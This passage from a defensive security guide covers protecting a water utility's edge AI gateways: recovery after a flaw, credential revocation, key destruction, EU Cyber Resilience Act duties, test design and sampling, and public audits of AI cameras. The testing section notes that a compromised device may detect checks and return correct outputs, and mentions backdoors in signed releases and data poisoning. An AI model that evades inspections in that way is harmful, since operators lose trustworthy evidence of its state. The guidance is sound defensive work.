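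Removing the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. If a gateway's logs show an unknown connection or an unexplained restart since it installed set 42, staff should replace the gateway with a spare and keep the original for investigation.

**Credential renewal.** An attacker who ran code in the inference service could have copied its credentials. The server issues new ones only after a gateway has restarted with set 43 and passed attestation, because an intruder could steal any issued earlier. The server then cancels the old ones. The old pump credential may be valid for another 60 days, so staff also have to cancel it on the equipment at the station. The device certificate can stay, because its private key never leaves the security chip. Finally, staff remove set 42 from the list of approved states so that any gateway still running it can't get new credentials.

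While the cellular link is down, a remote intruder can't use it to reach the 20 offline gateways, although someone at the station could still reach them. The gateways are most exposed when they reconnect. The utility therefore blocks their normal access in advance, so a returning gateway can reach only the update server until it has installed set 43 and passed attestation.

The reason for each outage determines which gateways technicians visit first. Suppose 12 gateways depend on a mobile mast that is out until Thursday because of storm damage, five have weak links that work for a few minutes a day, and three went silent for no known reason. Technicians should visit the three silent gateways on Monday, since an attacker may have cut them off. They bring set 43 and a fresh timestamp file on a memory stick, and check the cabinet and wiring for signs of interference. The five gateways with weak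 links can download the set in pieces. Technicians also visit any of the remaining 17 that haven't confirmed set 43 by Friday. They could visit all 17 in a morning or so.

The incident stays open until the register shows a confirmed safe set or a replacement for each of the 130 gateways. If it were closed on Tuesday, with 110 fixed, the other 20 could easily be forgotten.

### Lost and stolen devices

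When someone reports a gateway missing, the utility should block its certificate, cancel its SIM card and change any of its passwords that also work elsewhere. Staff should distrust any readings it has sent since someone last saw it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends a remote wipe, but that works only if the thief lets the gateway connect.

Encryption protects a stolen gateway less well than a stolen phone. A locked phone needs its owner's passcode, but a gateway has to restart by itself after a power cut, so its security chip unlocks the storage no matter who switches it on. The thief still has to break into the running system or read its memory to get the data. The gateway could fetch part of its key from a server at every start, but then, as with a key broker, it couldn't restart during a network outage. That might be acceptable for a camera that stores pictures of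 people, but not for a gateway that monitors a pump.

If a missing gateway turns up again, staff should either scrap it or reinstall everything on it and check for added hardware before reconnecting it.

### Retiring a device and destroying its keys

A retired gateway still holds credentials, logs and a model. Staff should first copy any records they need, then revoke its certificate and accounts and erase its storage. The current US guidance on erasure, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 edition. It distinguishes three methods: clearing, which stops simple attempts to recover data; purging, which should also prevent recovery with laboratory techniques; and destroying the storage itself.

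Overwriting every file is not enough on the flash storage that most edge devices use. A flash chip spreads its writes over spare areas to reduce wear, so old data can remain where ordinary software can't reach it. KillDisk, which sells overwriting software, acknowledges that overwriting such storage therefore doesn't count as purging it.

Cryptographic erasure avoids the problem by destroying the encryption key, which makes all the encrypted data unreadable at once, wherever it is on the chip. It works only under certain conditions:

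- The device encrypted all the sensitive data from the start. An unencrypted log from before someone switched encryption on may still be readable.
- The encryption is strong. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, gives NIST's minimum as 128-bit strength.
- No usable copy of the key survives, including in a backup.

The utility's model doesn't meet the last condition. All 400 gateways store the same encrypted file, and the utility keeps a copy of the model key, so wiping the key from one gateway doesn't destroy every copy. Anyone who later obtained the key could decrypt the file on the scrapped gateway. The utility should therefore encrypt each gateway's whole storage with a second key that exists only in that gateway, and destroy this second key when it retires the gateway.

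NIST's new edition shifts the focus from individual erasures to an organisation-wide programme. According to Blancco, which sells erasure products, the edition separates verification (checking that the operation finished) from validation (checking that the data is gone). For a gateway, staff could verify the erasure by reading the status the storage reports. To validate it, they could try to start the gateway, search the raw storage for known text such as station names, and confirm that the security chip no longer holds the key. Finding only random-looking data isn't sufficient, because encrypted data looks random whether or not the key survives. Staff should also confirm that the utility's servers refuse the old certificate.

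The record should include the manufacturer, model, serial number, method and technique. If a gateway is too broken to run the erase command, or never encrypted its storage and has no built-in purge function, staff should destroy the storage chip.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The utility can do little of this for its security cameras unless the manufacturer keeps fixing them. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires this for most connected products sold in the EU. A utility elsewhere may benefit if the manufacturer sells the same camera in the EU.

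| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that exploit a flaw | Send a warning within 24 hours of learning of it, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround | 11 September 2026 |
| Severe security incidents | Send a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that | 11 September 2026 |
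| Component list | Draw up a machine-readable software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies | 11 December 2027 |
| Support period | Fix flaws for at least five years, or for the expected time in use if that is shorter | 11 December 2027 |
| Old updates | Keep each security update available for at least 10 years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer | 11 December 2027 |
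| End of support | State the month and year when the customer buys the product | 11 December 2027 |

The act has changed since publication, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, so manufacturers should check the latest version before relying on a deadline. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties took effect on 11 September. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

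Reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single reporting platform described on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it would not apply to the runtime flaw above if researchers had found it and nobody had exploited it.

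The component list may cover only top-level dependencies, the parts a product uses directly, so a camera's list could name a vision library but omit the runtime inside it. Manufacturers must give the list to the authorities on request, but they don't have to give it to customers. A buyer who wants to search for a flawed runtime therefore still needs a contract that provides a full AIBOM.

The support rule is stronger. It requires the manufacturer to set a support period of at least five years that reflects how long customers can be expected to use the product. A manufacturer would struggle to justify only five years of support for a gateway designed to last 15.

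The act also requires security fixes to come separately from new features where technically possible, which would let the utility fix a camera without accepting a new AI model. But it makes automatic installation of security updates the default where appropriate. This default is sensible for a home camera but risky for a few hundred cameras at pumping stations, so the utility should use the act's guaranteed opt-out and keep trying updates on its test camera first.

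Products sold before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A utility that buys cameras in 2026 should therefore write the support period and update terms into the contract, or wait a year if its old cameras can last that long.

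## Testing whether the protections work

Suppose the water utility's staff tell the board that they have listed every gateway, signed every model, cancelled the old credentials and locked the alarm rules. A board member, auditor or insurer then has to decide whether to believe them. Policies and reports are weak evidence, because a gateway may not behave as its paperwork describes. Turning each statement into a claim that a test could prove wrong, and then running the test, gives stronger evidence.

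### One claim and one test for each kind of asset

| Asset | Claim | Evidence that supports it | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | The register lists every gateway, camera and modem | The register matches purchase records and network traffic | Visit randomly chosen stations and look for a device missing from the register |
| Models | Gateways run only approved models | Signatures are valid and hashes match | Load a copy of the pump-fault model with one byte changed |
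| Components | The AIBOM lists all the software on a gateway | The supplier generated it from the released files | Search a gateway's storage for a program that the AIBOM omits |
| Identities | Cancelled credentials stop working | The servers have an up-to-date list of blocked certificates | Revoke a test certificate, then try it on every server and on the pump's PLC |
| Control logic | Nobody can change a threshold without approval | Every recorded change has two names on it | Raise the alarm threshold through the rule file, the settings page and the sensor range |

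A refusal doesn't prove much by itself, because a broken gateway may refuse everything. After the gateway rejects the altered model, the tester should load the approved one and confirm that it runs. The tester should also try several kinds of bad file, since different bugs let different ones through. One could have a changed byte and the original signature, another could have a valid signature from a key the gateway doesn't trust, and a third could be an old release that the utility signed.

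For the revoked certificate, the tester should record how long each device takes to refuse it, as well as a pass or fail. If the servers refuse it after four minutes but the PLC still accepts it the next day, staff know to fix revocation on the PLC.

Three more tests cover the station as a whole:

- **Disconnect the network.** The tester unplugs the cellular antenna for longer than the gateway's short-lived credentials last, then raises the pressure reading to 160 psi. The local alarm should still sound.
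- **Feed in false readings.** A signal generator replaces the pressure sensor. With the sensor range set to 0 to 300 psi, a steady 9.9 milliamps looks like the normal 110 psi. The tester holds it there while a second sensor shows 180 psi, and times how long the control room takes to react.
- **Trip the manual override.** The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants overrides that work without "the AI's cooperation". The tester should therefore make the gateway keep sending stop commands while a technician tries to run the pump by hand. Switching the gateway off first would make the test too easy.

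### What to test on a bench

A test attack on live equipment becomes a real attack if the protection fails. The Centre advises testing AI systems in simulated or controlled environments, including under adversarial conditions, before live use. The utility could do this on a workbench with a spare gateway, a spare PLC, a signal generator and a lamp in place of the pump motor.

| Where | Tests | Reason |
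|---|---|---|
| Bench only | Altered models, raised thresholds, false readings, power cuts during an update | A failure could stop a pump or silence an alarm |
| Bench first, then a live station with staff on site | Network disconnection, manual override | The bench can't show whether the real switch is stuck or the staff know how to use it |
| Live stations | Searches for unlisted devices, comparison of settings, a revoked test certificate on the servers | These tests change nothing at the station |

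The spare gateway used for bench tests is probably clean, up to date and set up by the utility's most careful engineer. If it passes, the design can work, but staff still have to find out whether the 400 gateways in the field match the spare.

### Reading the storage independently

The easiest way to check a gateway is to request its file hashes, but an intruder who controls the gateway can falsify them. Oesch and colleagues conclude that a hash from an untrusted application "proves little". Attestation is stronger evidence, but a correct model in storage doesn't prove that the gateway used it for a later prediction.

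In an independent reading, a technician shuts the gateway down and examines its storage with another computer, so an intruder's software cannot hide anything. If the storage is encrypted, the technician may have to start the gateway from a memory stick with an inspection program that the security chip accepts, which still requires trusting the gateway's firmware. The technician should write down the thresholds in use before shutting the gateway down, because any override that exists only in memory will be lost.

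Reading a device's storage can reveal that its security patches are out of date. In September 2026, a website published the storage contents of a camera from Flock Safety, an American company whose AI cameras read number plates. Hackers had taken the camera from the street. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, found that the software build dated from June 2025, but its Android security patches stopped at June 2018. An inventory that listed only the build date would have made the camera look fairly up to date.

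Lee also found a key written into a library that 19 of the camera's 20 Flock apps shared. Lee presumes that anyone with this key could get credentials for any Flock camera, but did not try this and did not test the unpatched flaws on a camera. Flock said it had received no report through its disclosure process and had too little detail to assess the claims.

Staff can also test a gateway's behaviour by giving it readings for which the correct output is known. Oesch and colleagues warn that a compromised device may detect such tests and return the correct outputs. The utility should still run these tests, with new readings each time, because odd behaviour may be the only sign of a backdoor in an officially signed release.

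### Why 55 gateways, and why at random

Reading the storage of all 400 gateways would take a long time, so the utility can check a random sample. Suppose 20 gateways run altered files. The chance that the first one checked is clean is 380 out of 400. If it is, 379 of the remaining 399 are clean, and so on. The chance that all 55 gateways in a sample are clean is:

380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 × … × 326/346 ≈ 0.048

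A check of 55 therefore misses all 20 altered gateways about 5 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the utility can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 gateways are altered. It can't conclude that none are:

| Altered gateways in the fleet | Chance that a random check of 55 misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 5% |

Staff would have to check 380 gateways to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered one. Sampling can find widespread problems, such as a failed update or a contractor's repeated mistake, but it is poor at finding an intruder who needs only one station. The utility should check the few most dangerous stations every time, as well as a random sample.

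The calculation works only if every gateway has the same chance of selection. Suppose 100 stations are hard to reach, and staff choose all 55 gateways from the other 300 stations. If the 20 altered gateways are all at remote stations, the check will miss them every time. If 15 are at remote stations and five are nearby, it will miss all 20 about 36 per cent of the time. Altered files may well be more common at remote stations, where links are worse and visits are less frequent.

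A computer should draw the sample from the full register. If staff can't reach a station, they should keep it on the list until someone can visit it, rather than swap it for a closer one. They should announce the selection as late as possible so that nobody tidies up beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that an inspection always detects an altered file. If inspectors detect only 80 per cent of the altered files they check, the chance of missing all 20 rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Testers can estimate the detection rate by including a few deliberately altered spares in the workshop's inspections without telling the inspectors.

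### Measures that are hard to game

A board will probably want a few numbers that it can follow from year to year. These four would be hard to improve without improving the protection:

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time to locate every copy of a named model | An outsider picks the model without warning, after hiding two extra copies on workshop devices. The clock stops when staff have found both, along with all the others |
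| Share of devices that refuse an unsigned rule file | Once the bench test has succeeded, send the current rules with one comment changed and no signature. A gateway that wrongly accepts the file will behave as before |
| Time for a revocation to take full effect | Cancel a test credential and keep trying it until the last server and controller refuse it |
| Time a station can run without its AI | Disconnect the gateway from the pumps during a planned drill and record how long the station runs safely |

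Even these measures can mislead if staff leave out devices that don't respond. Suppose the utility sends the unsigned file to all 400 gateways, and 385 refuse it, five accept it and 10 are offline. Staff could report a success rate of 98.7 per cent by counting only the 390 that responded, or 96.3 per cent by counting all 400. The board should ask how many gateways fell into each of the three groups and why five accepted the file.

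Counts of documents are much easier to inflate. The utility could produce 400 AIBOMs in an afternoon by copying one file, and completeness scores count filled fields whether or not they are correct. The same goes for the number of policies approved or staff trained. Accurate AIBOMs still improve the first measure, because staff who have them will find the named model sooner, but simply producing more documents does not.

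### An order of work for a small organisation

A small operator, such as a town with three pumping stations, can't do everything at once. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advice for small and medium-sized organisations covers only detection and monitoring. It suggests switching on built-in antivirus or similar protection, using a firewall to flag unusual traffic, and collecting logs through a managed service. It also suggests setting alerts for new outgoing connections, jumps in processor use, error spikes, and changed versions or hashes.

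Most of this is cheap, and some of it may come with products the town already has. But a sealed camera won't run antivirus software, and an alert does little good if nobody knows what the device does or how to manage without it. The advice therefore makes more sense as the fourth step:

1. **List the devices and do the one-device exercise on the most important one.** Every later step depends on this list.
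2. **Take controllers and modems off the open internet and replace default passwords.** Attackers used these weaknesses in Poland and the United States, and fixing them costs little.
3. **Practise running a station without the AI, and keep offline copies of its rules and programs.** This limits the damage from any attack or fault, including ones nobody predicted.
4. **Switch on the monitoring that the Centre recommends.** Staff now know which connections are normal and have a fallback if an alert turns out to be real.
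5. **Ask for signed updates, a support period and a component list in the next purchase.** A small buyer has little chance of getting them after paying.
6. **Test every device once a year.** Sampling saves almost nothing in a small fleet. With 20 gateways, one of them altered, staff would have to check 19 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

The fourth step needs one change at a pumping station. The Centre suggests that small organisations automatically quarantine a device that triggers a basic rule. This is reasonable for an office camera, but an ordinary update can also make a processor busy enough to trigger a rule, and Oesch and colleagues warn that isolating a healthy device can do as much harm as an attack. The town could let the rule cut a gateway's outside connections without affecting its local alarm or the pump controls.

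Encrypted weights and attestation can wait unless a supplier includes them. The Centre's general AI primer treats AI security as an addition to ordinary IT security, so a town that hasn't dealt with its backups and passwords should do that first.

### Published audits and exercises

Few audits or exercises on edge AI fleets appear to be public. Some of the most detailed findings come from people who examined one or a few devices, often without the manufacturer's help.

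In August 2026, *Varovanie* (2026), a warning from Slovakia's National Security Authority (NBÚ), reported on an official check of a borrowed roadside speed camera, which the authorities don't describe as AI. The camera's communication interfaces didn't match its documentation, and the software that processed its measurements wasn't the software the supplier had declared. The camera also had preset remote access that the user could not fully control.

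A Slovak television channel found that the authority's detailed report on the speed cameras listed an undocumented cellular module and 12 preset Russian phone numbers, according to Politis' *Russian Technology Linked to ‘Cypriot’ Traffic Cameras in Slovakia*. A camera with its own modem can communicate without using the Interior Ministry's network. The ministry had said there was no danger of data theft because the cameras would be on a closed network, according to *Slovakia finds Russian backdoor in traffic speed cameras* (Cimpanu, 2026). Cimpanu adds that secure boot was off and that the camera could run code it received by text message.

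The investigators needed only one borrowed camera because they were testing a claim about the design, which every unit of that model probably shares. Testing one camera would not have shown whether someone had tampered with particular cameras in the field. It is also unclear how many cameras there were. Cimpanu writes that the ministry had "allegedly" installed 279, while *Do kamier sa dalo nabúrať na diaľku* (Nemec, 2026) mentions two trial cameras, since removed. The ministry paused the project and promised an independent assessment.

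Flock's cameras have had more scrutiny than most. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) lists 51 findings, 22 of which had entries in the CVE catalogue. Flock Safety (2025) replied that exploiting them would require physical access and detailed knowledge of the hardware, and that customers didn't need to do anything. Requiring physical access gives little protection to a camera beside a road, as the later theft showed. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* also reports that outsiders could watch live video from other Flock models online.

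Flock has since hired the security company Bishop Fox to attack all its hardware and software. Security Systems News' *Flock Safety engages Bishop Fox to bolster cybersecurity for public safety platform* reports a promise to share the results openly, but detailed results do not seem to be public. A buyer should ask for them, including which devices the testers examined and which attacks they left out.

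Customers can find problems without taking a camera apart. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that 29 of their 30 Flock cameras had allowed searches by other agencies across the state since installation. More than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to Berkeley's police oversight board (Berkeley PAB, 2026). The Mountain View police chief shut down all 30 cameras. Comparing the settings in use with the approved ones every month would probably have caught this much sooner.

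DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to make testing more systematic. Its *SABER* programme aims to create a team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions. DARPA acknowledges that the military has only a limited ability to test deployed AI systems for weaknesses, and that their security risks remain largely unknown. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the plan includes four exercises on ground vehicles over nine months, followed by a similar stage with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants the team to attack sensors, data links and the surroundings as well as the model.

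Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract for the work (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. Oesch and colleagues also note that researchers have no consistent way to compare attacks and defences across different hardware. For now, the utility can compare its test results with its own from the year before, but it can hardly compare them with those of other organisations.
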